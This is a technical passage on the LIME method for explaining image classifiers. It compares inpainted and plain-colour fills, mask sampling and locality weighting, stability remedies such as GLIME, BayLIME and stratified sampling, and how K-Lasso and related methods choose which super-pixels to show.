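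An example with a large white dog suggests why LIME-G was also more consistent between runs. With generated fills, the scores stayed high unless the mask covered the dog's eye, so every run identified the eye. LIME-G tended to be more consistent on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but plain LIME tended to be more consistent on birds and medium-sized objects.

In 2026, Lindl and colleagues repeated the comparison with LIME's default mean-colour fill and added a newer inpainter, LaMa. They call their version LILI. Using 10,000 photographs with five masks each, they measured how natural three kinds of masked image looked by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that InceptionV3 extracts from real and altered images. A lower distance indicates more natural images.

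| Fill | Distance from real images | Consistency (Kendall's W) | Saliency metric | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region's mean colour | 30.5 | 0.889 | −1.625 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill (LIME-G) | 56.5 | 0.723 | −1.637 | 8.7 |
| LaMa (LILI) | 6.7 | 0.852 | −1.766 | 12.1 |

By this measure, DeepFill's images are less natural than images filled with flat patches of mean colour, so a generated fill isn't necessarily realistic. LaMa's images score far better than DeepFill's.

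The consistency results are the reverse of Agarwal and Nguyen's, probably because one study compared LIME-G with plain LIME using a grey fill and the other with plain LIME using the mean colour. A grey fill drives many scores to zero and makes plain LIME unstable. The mean colour leaves more of the picture intact, so it is harder for LIME-G to improve on plain LIME. The studies also used different networks, numbers of masked images and measures of agreement.

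Lindl and colleagues suggest another reason why generated fills are less consistent. A region hidden with mean colour always looks the same, but an inpainter fills it differently depending on which other regions are hidden, so the region's coefficient averages over many different replacements. This variation can also be useful. If an object spans two super-pixels, the inpainter may restore it when only one is hidden and remove it when both are.

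The saliency metric crops the image to the highlighted area, enlarges the crop, and rewards small crops that the network still classifies correctly. LILI's lead of 0.14 over plain LIME is equivalent to making the crop about 13% smaller while the network's score for the class stays the same. The gain is modest, and it was measured on 100 images whose saliency scores vary widely.

LaMa can also undo the masking by painting the hidden object back in. Quickshift often leaves a thin rim of an object outside its super-pixel, and in a photograph of rose hips, LaMa used these visible traces to restore the hidden hips. Lindl and colleagues therefore enlarge every hidden region by a few pixels. With 8 extra pixels, LaMa painted background where the hips had been. Over all 100 images, though, the average saliency score was best with 3 extra pixels (−1.816), and it was worse with 8 (−1.692) than with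 none, perhaps because enlarged regions start to cover neighbouring super-pixels.

Their main example is a photograph that the network classifies as "band-aid". They tried eight simple fills, including black and averages of the region, its neighbours and the whole image. None of these gave the band-aid the highest coefficient, but LaMa did. They chose this image because default LIME fails on it, so it doesn't show how often default LIME fails.

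Diffusion models, which build a picture from noise in many small steps, can produce even better fills. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) surveys recent work on generated fills, including medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. In the same paper, Lindl and colleagues remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone images, using SAM to outline them and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate the new content. They consider this too slow to scale well. If a model took two seconds per image, a thousand masked images would take more than half an hour. For a few deliberate edits, such as removing one animal from a scene, the time would hardly matter.

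### What the second model adds

With a generated fill, a coefficient depends on both the classifier and the network that generates the fill, but the user usually wants to learn only about the classifier. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such fills can introduce artifacts. If LIME-G gives a region a strange coefficient, the cause may be the classifier or something that DeepFill generated.

Agarwal and Nguyen show one way this can happen. When they hid a bird and kept the background, DeepFill painted a believable background over it. When they kept the bird and hid the background, DeepFill filled the space with feathers and beaks copied from the bird. LIME hides about half of the regions at random, so some of its masks will leave the object mostly visible and the background mostly hidden. An inpainter may also do badly on kinds of image it wasn't trained on. LaMa, for example, was trained on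 photographs of places and celebrities' faces, not on mammograms or scanned invoices.

A better inpainter would reduce these errors, but it could make another problem worse. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. When a mask hides one patch of snow, a good inpainter fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The score doesn't change, so the patch gets a coefficient near zero. Unless a mask hides nearly all the snow at once, the explanation won't show that the classifier relies on it. Filling with the mean colour has the same weakness here, because the mean colour of a patch of snow is white. A black fill would change the snow, but it would also make the image look strange.

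Defenders of generated fills can fairly reply that every fill makes assumptions. Black is neutral only if the classifier doesn't associate it with any class, and Jain and colleagues showed that this condition can fail badly. But a plain colour's assumption is simple and the same for every image, while an inpainter's assumptions come from its training data, are hard to inspect, and change with every mask.

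For photographs of objects against ordinary backgrounds, I think a good inpainter is worth the extra time. If the suspected fault is in the background, or the images are unlike the inpainter's training images, a plain colour is probably safer. The user can check either choice by looking at the masked images and their predicted classes. If the classifier labels a third of them "jigsaw puzzle", the fill is disturbing it. The user can also test a colour fill by hiding every region at once. If the classifier still gives "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, the fill isn't hiding the dog.

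## Sampling and weighting the masked images

Besides the fill, LIME needs a rule for which super-pixels each mask hides and how much weight each masked image gets in the fit. The method is meant to be local, describing how the classifier treats images close to the original. Only the masks and the locality weights can make it local, and with the software's default settings they do very little to achieve this.

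### The paper and the software

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) describe a different procedure from the one most people run. They first draw the number of visible regions, with every number equally likely, and then pick that many regions at random. With 60 regions, a mask is as likely to show 55 as 30. Masked images farther from the original get less weight. The paper suggests measuring this distance with cosine distance for text and L2 distance for images (quoted in the research notes *02 understanding lime*). L2 is straight-line distance, which between a mask and the full image equals the square root of the number of hidden regions.

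The software tosses a fair coin for every region and uses cosine distance for images as well. LIME's documentation gives the defaults as a bandwidth of 0.25 and 1,000 masked images, the first of which is the original itself. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight then depends only on how many regions are hidden. For s hidden regions out of d, and a bandwidth ν, it is

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

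The part in the outer brackets is the cosine distance. If 30 of 60 regions are hidden, the distance is 1 − √0.5 = 0.293. Dividing its square, 0.086, by 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 gives 0.69, so the weight is exp(−0.69) = 0.50.

A mask's weight depends only on how many super-pixels it hides, so a mask that hides 30 super-pixels of sky gets the same weight as one that hides 30 super-pixels of the dog.

### How local the default fit is

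The weights themselves look sensible, but the coin tosses almost never produce the masks that would get the high ones. For an image with 60 regions:

| Hidden regions | Weight | Chance of hiding exactly this many |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (10%) | 0.98 | 1 in 23 billion |
| 15 (25%) | 0.87 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 30 (50%) | 0.50 | 1 in 10 |
| 45 (75%) | 0.14 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 54 (90%) | 0.02 | 1 in 23 billion |

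About 97% of masks hide between 22 and 38 regions, and their weights range only from 0.72 down to 0.29. The weighting lowers the average number of hidden regions from 30 to about 29. Weighting every masked image equally would give almost the same coefficients.

In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) describe the masked images as a shell around the original, with almost none near it. The sampling in the 2016 paper would fill the inside of this shell. Combined with the software's weights, it would lower the average share of hidden regions to about 30% and give about a fifth of the total weight to masks that hide a tenth of the image or less.

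With the default settings, "local" means little more than that all the masked images come from the same photograph. A coefficient is roughly the average change in the score when a region appears while half of the others are hidden. This can differ a lot from the change near the original image. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if at least one ear is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding one ear of the original doesn't change the score, but random masks hide the other ear half the time, so each ear gets a coefficient of about 0.4. If the classifier instead needs both ears to give 0.9, hiding one ear of the original lowers the score by 0.8, but the coefficient is still about 0.4. Only masks that hide very little would distinguish the two classifiers.

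Lowering the bandwidth doesn't solve the problem, because it only changes the weights of the masks that the software has already drawn. At a bandwidth of 0.05, a mask that hides 22 regions gets nearly 7,000 times the weight of one that hides 30. The fit then depends on a handful of masked images, which still hide more than a third of the picture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) say in *BayLIME* that there is no effective way to find the best bandwidth, and that users have to try several and see whether the explanations make sense. Users who do this can easily choose the bandwidth that gives the explanation they expected.

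Other libraries use different values. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same software, sets the bandwidth to 25 and uses 5,000 masked images. Cosine distance between masks never exceeds 1, so every weight is above 0.999 and the weighting has almost no effect. Xplique uses Euclidean (L2) distance with a bandwidth of 45 and only 150 masked images. Its documentation warns that users must adapt the bandwidth to the size of their inputs, or all the weights may be close to 0.

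### Why repeated runs disagree

Each run draws new masks and so gets slightly different coefficients, which can change the order of regions whose coefficients are close together. With 60 regions, 1,000 masked images and a typical gap of 0.1 between the classifier's scores and the best linear model, the error formula for equally weighted masks gives an error of about 0.0065 in each coefficient. If two regions have true coefficients of 0.030 and 0.025, a run will put them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. With 4,000 masked images this falls to 13%. A region with a coefficient of 0.2 will come first in practically every run, so two explanations can agree on the main region and differ on the fourth and fifth.

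With few masked images, explanations of the same prediction differ visibly between runs. Zhao and colleagues explained InceptionV3's prediction of "Bernese mountain dog" three times, using about 100 masked images each time, and the runs highlighted noticeably different regions. On their hardware, an application that needed an answer within 20 seconds had time for only about that many images.

The regions can also change from run to run, since quickshift has its own random seed. Studies of consistency usually fix the segmentation, so ordinary users may see more variation than these studies report. Setting both seeds makes every run identical, but the same random error remains in each one.

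Agreement between runs is therefore only partial evidence that an explanation is right. A program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly consistent. An explanation can be wrong because the run used too few masks, which left its coefficients far from the values that endless sampling would give. Repeated runs reveal this error, and more masks reduce it. But the values from endless sampling can also be misleading, for instance because the fill disturbs the classifier or the masks hide too much, and then every run has the same error.

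Lindl and colleagues found a Kendall's W of 0.889 for default LIME, but only for the ten strongest regions. The full rankings probably agree less, because the order of the weak regions is mostly chance.

The simplest remedy is to use more masked images. S-LIME, one of the methods in the survey by Knab and colleagues, estimates how many are needed for a stable explanation. The other remedies change which masks LIME draws, how it weights them, or what it combines them with.

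### Stratified sampling

Rashid and colleagues noticed that LIME can fail when an image is divided into many small regions. In one photograph, a ResNet-50 recognised a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. When they divided the photograph into 50 regions, the masked images' scores varied widely and LIME picked out a clear area. As they increased the number of regions to 200, the scores bunched together and the coefficients became small and nearly equal.

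Their remedy draws a new probability q between 0 and 1 for each mask and then shows every region with probability q. This makes every number of visible regions equally likely, just as in the 2016 paper. To avoid favouring the rare masks, they then multiply the locality weight of a mask with v visible regions by

(d + 1) · C(d, v) / 2^d

where C(d, v) is the number of ways to choose v regions out of d. With 60 regions, a half-hidden mask gets a factor of 6.3, and a mask that hides only six gets a factor of about 3 billionths.

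The factor cancels most of what the new sampling achieves. It gives the nearly complete images almost no weight, and with unlimited samples the coefficients would be the same as LIME's. Most of the classifier runs also contribute little. By the standard formula for effective sample size, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, 1,000 of these masks are equivalent to about 225 equally weighted ones for an image with 60 regions, and about 125 for one with 200. If the software applies the factor as the paper gives it, we should expect less consistent results than with ordinary LIME.

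Rashid and colleagues tested the method on 150 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions, with ten runs of 1,000 masked images for each. They report a much wider range of scores than with ordinary LIME, larger differences among the coefficients, and a higher average R². When ordinary LIME already had a good range of scores, the two methods gave similar explanations.

None of these measures shows that the explanations were more accurate. The range of scores necessarily widens when the sample includes nearly complete images. Coefficients also spread out when they contain more random error, and R² rises when a surrogate with 200 coefficients is fitted to the equivalent of 125 masked images. The hyena pictures are more persuasive because the explanations, each averaged over ten runs, kept highlighting the same spot as the number of regions changed, which random error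 would be unlikely to cause. But Rashid and colleagues didn't measure how well single runs agreed.

Their analysis uses cosine distance but defines the weight without the 2 in the denominator. A half-hidden image would then get a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50, which changes little here because nearly all the masks hide about half the image.

Leaving out the correction factor would make the fit truly local and would take only a few lines of code. Rashid and colleagues mention a version in which all numbers of visible regions count equally, but they didn't test it. A local fit would also have a drawback, since hiding one or two small regions often changes the score very little. Consistent with this, Pihlgren and Främling found that nearly full or nearly empty masks did worse than random ones on their measure.

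### GLIME: moving the weights into the draw

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes the instability to weights that are almost zero, but this conclusion depends on how distance is measured. It follows the 2016 paper in using L2 distance between masks, but keeps the bandwidth of 0.25, which the software pairs with cosine distance. Its formula gives a mask with s hidden regions a weight of exp(−s/0.25²), or exp(−16s). A mask that hides one region gets a weight of about 0.0000001, and one that hides 10 out of 20 gets about 10^−70. With cosine distance, the second mask would get 0.50.

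With weights this small, the ridge penalty outweighs the data, so all the coefficients shrink towards zero. Each additional hidden region also divides the weight by about nine million, so the order of the coefficients depends almost entirely on the few masks that hide the fewest regions.

Tan and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier and the same segmentation each time. They compared the 20 highest-ranked regions of each run by the Jaccard index, this time counting shared regions instead of shared area. The index was about 0.4 even with over 2,000 masked images, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions. R² was close to zero. Switching off the weights made LIME more stable, but it made hardly any difference at bandwidths of 1 and 5.

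They have found a serious fault, but it occurs only with a combination of settings that the user has to select. With the default cosine distance and bandwidth of 0.25, no weight can be lower than exp(−8), or 0.0003. The weights of 1,000 masked images add up to about 500, so the default ridge penalty shrinks a coefficient by less than 1%.

Their solution, GLIME-Binomial, is to draw masks in proportion to their weights and then count them all equally. Each region is visible with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth. Tan and colleagues prove that this converges to the same explanation as LIME with L2 weights. The idea is sound, because LIME otherwise pays for classifier runs and then ignores most of the results. The third and fourth columns below give the Jaccard index between runs:

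| Bandwidth | Chance that a region is hidden | 128 masked images | 1,024 masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

Unless the code differs from the paper's formula, the near-perfect agreement in the top row gives no information about the classifier. Under that formula, which produces the second column, a region is hidden once in nine million draws, so 1,024 masks of 60 regions will almost certainly hide nothing. The classifier then receives the original photograph 1,024 times, and every coefficient is zero. A program that breaks ties in a fixed order would return the same 20 regions on every run.

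At a bandwidth of 5 (the bottom row), the method keeps or hides each region with nearly equal probability and weights every mask equally, which is close to what the software does by default. This row therefore suggests that two default runs with about 1,000 masked images share roughly 16 of their top 20 regions, considerably more than the 11 that Tan and colleagues found for LIME with L2 weights.

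The GLIME paper also claims that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. This claim is based on two bounds, each giving a number of masked images sufficient to reach a certain accuracy. The bound for LIME is far larger, but LIME may reach that accuracy with fewer images than its bound. The paper's experiments with small bandwidths are better evidence that GLIME-Binomial converges faster.

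A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the original image instead of hiding regions and fits the surrogate to the noise, so the user doesn't need to choose a fill. Its Jaccard index was high, between 0.865 and 0.915 at every bandwidth and sample size in the paper's comparison. But unlike hiding regions, this method measures how the score responds to small changes in the pixels, and the score may change sharply when slight noise is added to a region the classifier doesn't need for its prediction.

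Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 in two tests, with ten participants in each. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against 2.33 for LIME. If LIME ran with the same L2 weights here, its coefficients were close to zero, and many people would probably have preferred LIME's default to that version too.

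### BayLIME: adding prior knowledge

Zhao and colleagues reduce the effect of random masks by combining LIME's estimate with a prior, an opinion about the coefficients that the user forms beforehand. For a single region, the combined coefficient is

w · prior + (1 − w) · estimate, with w = λ / (λ + αN)

N is the total locality weight of the masked images that show the region. λ represents the user's confidence in the prior, and α rises as the scores fit a linear model more closely. In one experiment, λ/α is 200. Suppose LIME uses 100 masked images with a weight of 0.5 each, and half of them show the region. Then N is 25, and the prior makes up 200/(200 + 25), or 89%, of the result. With 1,000 masked images, N is 250 and the prior's share falls to 44%.

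This makes runs agree whether or not the prior is accurate. If two runs estimate a region's coefficient at 0.02 and 0.10, BayLIME with a prior of 0.06 and 100 masked images returns 0.056 and 0.064. If the prior is wrongly set to zero, it returns 0.002 and 0.011, and both results understate the region's importance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior may lead to explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a prior is evidence and that it would be unwise to discard evidence without a good reason.

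The BayLIME paper measures agreement over 200 repeated explanations. Its main results come from a table of house prices, though it reports the same patterns for images. LIME's agreement was very low with fewer than 200 samples. BayLIME without an informative prior was no better than LIME, so the whole gain came from the prior. In some settings, agreement was lowest at an intermediate number of samples. With very few samples, the explanation is determined by the prior, which is the same in every run, so agreement can be highest when the explanations reflect the classifier least. With very many samples, agreement is high because the random error is small.

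The prior also made explanations less sensitive to the bandwidth, for the same reason. It doesn't depend on the bandwidth, so the larger its share of the explanation, the less the bandwidth affects the result. Zhao and colleagues keep LIME's default weighting, presumably with cosine distance, and their argument doesn't require weights close to zero.

Unlike most work on stability, theirs includes a test with a known answer. They used two traffic-sign classifiers that attackers had trained to misclassify any image containing a small patch, called a trigger. A good explanation of such a mistake should highlight the trigger. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a program designed to reconstruct triggers. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger.

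| Method | Overlap on BadNet | Overlap on TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| LIME alone | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |

BayLIME performs better on both, though its gains over LIME are small. On BadNet it did slightly better than LIME even though NeuralCleanse's reconstruction never overlapped the trigger. In the printed example, the reconstruction is right beside the trigger, so it could still have guided the explanation towards the correct area.

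In another test, the prior came from Grad-CAM. With about 100 to 400 masked images, BayLIME had better insertion and deletion scores than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, but its lead over LIME and SHAP shrank as the number grew. BayLIME is therefore most useful when the classifier takes a lot of compute to run and the user has an independent source of information. It offers little benefit to someone who can run the classifier on several thousand masked images. A prior from Grad-CAM also requires access to the inside of the network, which LIME was designed not to need.

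### MPS-LIME: showing only neighbouring regions

Choosing super-pixels by coin toss scatters the visible regions across the image, and fragments such as half an ear and a paw may not resemble anything the classifier was trained on. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) therefore keeps neighbouring super-pixels together. It represents the super-pixels as a graph and links those that touch. Each mask shows one super-pixel, two that touch, or three that all touch one another, and hides the rest.

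With 60 regions there are about 350 such masks. The method uses all of them instead of drawing at random, so every run with the same segmentation should give the same explanation. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, and repeatability would be little evidence of accuracy anyway. They measured speed and fit on six photographs with Inception. The average time fell from 237 to 123 seconds because the method makes fewer masked images, and the average R² rose from 0.59 to 0.94. The surrogate's prediction for the original image also improved. For a chameleon that Inception scored at 0.99, LIME's surrogate predicted 1.63 and theirs predicted 0.98.

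But these masks hide at least 95% of a picture with 60 regions, about as far from the original as a mask can get. A classifier will often score such fragments near zero. If the fit also includes the original, as it does in the standard software, a high R² is easy to reach. Suppose all 350 fragments score 0 and the original scores 1. A surrogate that gives every region the same coefficient has an R² of 0.95 and predicts 0.95 for the original, but it doesn't show which region matters. The real scores are surely less extreme, but this example shows why R² values from different sets of masks aren't comparable.

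Shi and colleagues use L2 distance and don't report a bandwidth. If the bandwidth was small, every masked image would have had almost zero weight, for the same reason as in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

### Weighting by how the images look

The number of hidden regions is a crude measure of how much an image has changed. With the mean-colour fill, hiding ten patches of clear sky barely changes the picture, far less than hiding ten patches of a face. VisuaLIME's guide recommends comparing the images themselves instead, and two studies have done so with measures that imitate human vision.

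Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, replace cosine distance with either of two such measures. MS-SSIM compares the local structure of two images at several scales. NLPD splits both images into layers of coarse and fine detail, adjusts each layer for local contrast, and compares the results. They wanted explanations to change little under everyday damage such as blur, snow or JPEG compression. They paired 70 ImageNet photographs with damaged copies and kept the pairs for which InceptionV3 predicted the same top two classes. For each pair, they explained both images and summed the squared pixel differences between the two maps. The average was 1,181 with cosine distance, 739 with MS-SSIM and 756 with NLPD.

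Those are reductions of 37% and 36%, and both measures beat cosine distance for every type of damage, but the results vary widely between pairs, with standard deviations of 700 to 1,000. The score also adds up squared differences without adjusting for the size of the coefficients. If the new weights made every coefficient 21% smaller, the score would fall by 37% even though no region had changed its rank. Comparing rankings would have avoided this problem.

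The test also does not show how much of the difference between the maps comes from the damage. A damaged photograph is segmented along different borders, and the random masks also make the maps differ. Explaining each clean photograph twice would have shown how much two maps differ when the image is unchanged.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, also change the fill. They argue that the surrogate should learn from images like those the classifier was trained on. Since nobody can sample from all real photographs, they alter the switched-off regions with noise, blur or lower contrast, which can occur in ordinary pictures. They tested this with a vision transformer on 25 images, each with damaged versions at four strengths.

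Weighting by MS-SSIM again brought the explanations of clean and damaged images closer together, whatever the fill. With cosine distance, using a fill that matched the damage, such as blurred regions for blurred photographs, also helped or at least did no harm, but this pattern disappeared with MS-SSIM.

Kleinlein and colleagues use the same score, and their fills make its weakness worse. Their mildest blur averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours, which most people would hardly notice in a 224 by 224 pixel image. Switching a region off this way will usually change the classifier's output very little, which makes both the coefficients and the squared differences between any two maps small. The masked images look natural mainly because the regions are still there, and the coefficients measure how a slight blur affects the classifier's output.

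## Fitting the sparse linear model and choosing how many super-pixels to keep

After the classifier has scored the masked images, LIME still has to reduce 60 or 70 regions to a handful that a person can look at. The 2016 paper does this during fitting with K-Lasso, which chooses K regions and estimates coefficients only for those. The public software normally fits a coefficient for every region and selects which ones to show when it draws the picture. Both methods often highlight the same regions, but the R² is for the K-region model in the first and for the full model in the second.

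### How K-Lasso chooses the regions

Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K nonzero coefficients. Fitting a model to every possible set of K regions and keeping the one with the smallest weighted error would find the best model under this limit. This is manageable for K = 5 and 60 regions, which give 5.5 million sets, but K = 10 and 72 regions give about 536 billion, which would take 17 years at a thousand fits per second. K-Lasso therefore approximates the best model in two steps.

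The first step uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the classifier's score for masked image i, zᵢⱼ is 1 if region j is visible in that image, β₀ is the intercept, βⱼ is the coefficient of region j, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients instead, so a coefficient close to zero costs almost nothing and the fit has no reason to remove it. The Lasso charges at the same rate however small the coefficient is. If a region reduces the error by less than this charge, its coefficient is exactly zero.

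The user doesn't have to guess which λ leaves K regions, because an algorithm can follow the solution as λ falls from a very high value to zero. This sequence of solutions is the Lasso path. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, describe the usual way to compute it, called least angle regression:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero. The model then predicts the average score for every mask, and the residuals are the differences between the real scores and this prediction.

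2. Find the region whose visibility is most strongly correlated with the residuals, and move its coefficient away from zero.

3. As this coefficient grows, it explains more of the scores, and the region's correlation with the residuals falls. When another region's correlation is equally strong, that region enters, and from then on both coefficients move together.

4. Continue in this way, adding one region at a time. If a coefficient returns to zero on the way, its region leaves the model.

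The program applies the locality weights by multiplying each mask and its score by the square root of that mask's weight before fitting the model. K-Lasso stops when the model contains K regions.

The second step discards the Lasso's coefficients and refits the chosen regions by least squares, without a penalty. The refit is necessary because the penalty has shrunk all the coefficients towards zero by different proportions. The last region to enter has a coefficient near zero, however much it contributes to the score, because the path stopped soon after it entered.

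The refit corrects the size of the coefficients but not the choice of regions. Zhou and colleagues point out that the Lasso is known to select irrelevant features early. If it selects a patch of lawn that happened to be visible in several high-scoring masked images, the refit will again give the patch a positive coefficient because it uses the same images.

### An example with three regions

Suppose an image has three regions and the classifier's score is f = 0.1 + 0.5·z₁·z₂ + 0.3·z₃. Regions 1 and 2 could be the two halves of a dog's face, which the classifier recognises only if both are visible, and region 3 could be the dog's collar. Three regions give only eight masks, so we can score them all instead of drawing them at random, and give them equal weight.

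| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 |

Because every combination occurs once, each least-squares coefficient is the average score with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. This gives 0.525 − 0.225 = 0.30 for the collar and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for each half of the face.

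Here the Lasso coefficient of a region equals its least-squares coefficient minus λ/4, or zero if that would be negative. The path looks like this:

| λ | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The collar enters the model first, just below λ = 1.2. At λ = 1.0, its coefficient is still only 0.05, a sixth of the least-squares value. Without the refit, an explanation using this λ would greatly understate the collar's contribution.

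After the refit, the three possible explanations are:

| K | Surrogate | R² | Prediction for the original | Real score with only these regions visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 + 0.30·z₃ | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.100 + 0.25·z₁ + 0.30·z₃ | 0.55 | 0.650 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.025 + 0.25·z₁ + 0.25·z₂ + 0.30·z₃ | 0.77 | 0.775 | 0.9 |

With K = 1, the explanation is just the collar. Yet hiding the collar in the original image lowers the score by only 0.3, while hiding either half of the face lowers it by 0.5. Each half of the face gets a coefficient of only 0.25 because the other half is hidden in half of the masks, and in those masks, showing the remaining half doesn't change the score. Someone who sees only the collar highlighted would probably conclude that the face matters less than the collar.

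With K = 2, the program has to choose between two equal regions. Both halves of the face enter the exact path at λ = 1.0, so the path goes directly from one region to three. The table shows region 1, but region 2 would be an equally good choice. If LIME drew the masks at random, about half of the runs would highlight the left side of the face and the others the right. A reader who compared two runs that highlighted different sides might think that the classifier's behaviour was unclear, although the difference came only from the choice of K.

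Even the full fit predicts 0.775 for the original image, whose real score is 0.9, and a larger K can't help because there are no more regions to add. The missing 0.23 of R² comes from an interaction between the two halves of the face, which a sum of separate contributions can't express. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) can express it because it replaces the linear model with a regression tree, which splits on whether one region is visible, then another, and gives a predicted score at the end of each branch. A tree with six end points would reproduce all eight scores exactly. But the reader would have to follow branches instead of looking at highlighted regions, and a tree for 60 regions has to stay very small to be readable.

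### Forward selection and largest weights

K-Lasso is one of several ways to select regions in LIME's public software. The documentation also lists forward selection, which adds one region at a time, and "highest weights", which fits the model on all the regions and keeps the K with the largest coefficients.

Forward selection starts with an empty model, tries each region, and keeps the one that gives the best fit. It then tries each remaining region alongside those already kept, and repeats this until it has K regions. According to the manual of the R package lime, it measures the fit with a ridge regression. Selecting six of 60 regions takes 60 + 59 + 58 + 57 + 56 + 55 = 345 small regressions, but no extra classifier runs. According to the documentation, this requires a lot of computation when K is high. Unlike the Lasso path, forward selection also never drops a region it has added.

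The largest-weight method needs only one regression to select regions. It ranks them by the absolute size of their coefficients, so strong evidence against the class counts as much as strong evidence for it.

All these methods would usually choose the same regions from LIME's default masks. The software shows or hides each region with equal probability, independently of the others, so each region's effect on the error is almost independent of which other regions are in the model. The best K regions are therefore approximately the K with the largest coefficients, and choosing them approximates the result of an exhaustive search, which is intractable in general. The Lasso path and forward selection find these regions too, except when chance correlations change the order of regions with similar coefficients.

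The 2016 paper instead draws the number of visible regions first, so if one region is visible, many others probably are too. The correlation between any two regions is 1/3, so leaving a region out of the model shifts part of its effect onto the coefficients of those that remain. Suppose K = 10, the masks have equal weight, and the omitted regions would together have added 0.3 to the score. Each of the ten refitted coefficients then rises by 0.3/12, or 0.025, so together they include 0.25 that comes from the omitted regions. With coin-toss masks, leaving regions out hardly affects the other coefficients, and the omitted regions' average contribution goes into the intercept.

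### A sparse fit and a sparse display

With default settings, the image software includes every region in the model. The function that explains an image has a setting for the maximum number of regions, and its documented default is 100,000, far more than any normal segmentation produces. A separate function draws the explanation. It has a setting with the same name but a default of 5, and it shows only regions with positive coefficients unless the user asks for others.

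The final fit is a ridge regression, so the picture is sparse but the surrogate is not. Garreau and Mardaoui give the penalty as λ = 1, the scikit-learn default, and treat it as zero in their analysis. Tan and colleagues write the same objective as an average over the n masked images, which makes the penalty λ/n. With λ fixed at 1, the penalty therefore shrinks the coefficients less as the user adds masked images.

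This can confuse users who want to change K. Raising the number in the drawing function from 5 to 10 shows five more regions from the same model, whereas setting the number in the explaining function to 5 produces a different model with five coefficients. The default selection method, "auto", also depends on the number in the explaining function. It uses forward selection for up to six regions and picks the largest weights for seven or more, so going from K = 6 to K = 7 changes the method as well as the number of regions. The paper's K-Lasso runs only if the user selects it by name. In a paper, "LIME with five super-pixels" could refer to any of these procedures.

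In its usual mode, the drawing function leaves out regions with negative coefficients. If a user limits the model to ten regions and four have negative coefficients, the function can show at most six.

With coin-toss masks, a sparse display gives almost the same coefficients as a sparse fit, and the user can show more or fewer regions without refitting. The drawback is that the software reports R² for the full surrogate, even when the user displays only part of it. In the three-region example, a user who fits all three regions and displays only the collar sees an R² of about 0.77, but a model that contains only the collar has an R² of 0.32. Anyone who displays five regions should therefore refit the model to those five and report the new R². This takes a fraction of a second because the scores already exist.

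### Choosing K

Most users keep 5 super-pixels because that is the drawing function's default, or 10 because Ribeiro and colleagues used 10 for the guitar picture. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't present 10 as a tested choice. They suggest that K, the number of super-pixels to keep, could be as large as the user can handle or vary between images, but they kept it constant and left other values to future work.

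Their experiments on text don't show how many super-pixels to keep for an image. They used K = 6 when people compared two classifiers and K = 10 when people picked out words to remove from the training data, without varying K in either case. In a test without human participants, LIME with K = 10 found over 90% of the words that a classifier used. But they had trained those classifiers to use at most ten words for any document, so ten was the right number by design, whereas nobody knows in advance how many regions an image network uses.

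The same K also covers different shares of the image under different segmentations. Five squares of a 4×4 grid cover 31% of the image, while five squares of a 14×14 grid cover 2.6%. The Eskimo dog photograph in *LIMEtree* is split into only 11 regions, so the usual five highlighted regions are nearly half of them. VisuaLIME takes a coverage instead of a number of regions, set to 0.2 in its introductory example. If coverage is the share of the image to highlight, as the name suggests, it stays comparable when the regions get smaller.

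#### R² against K

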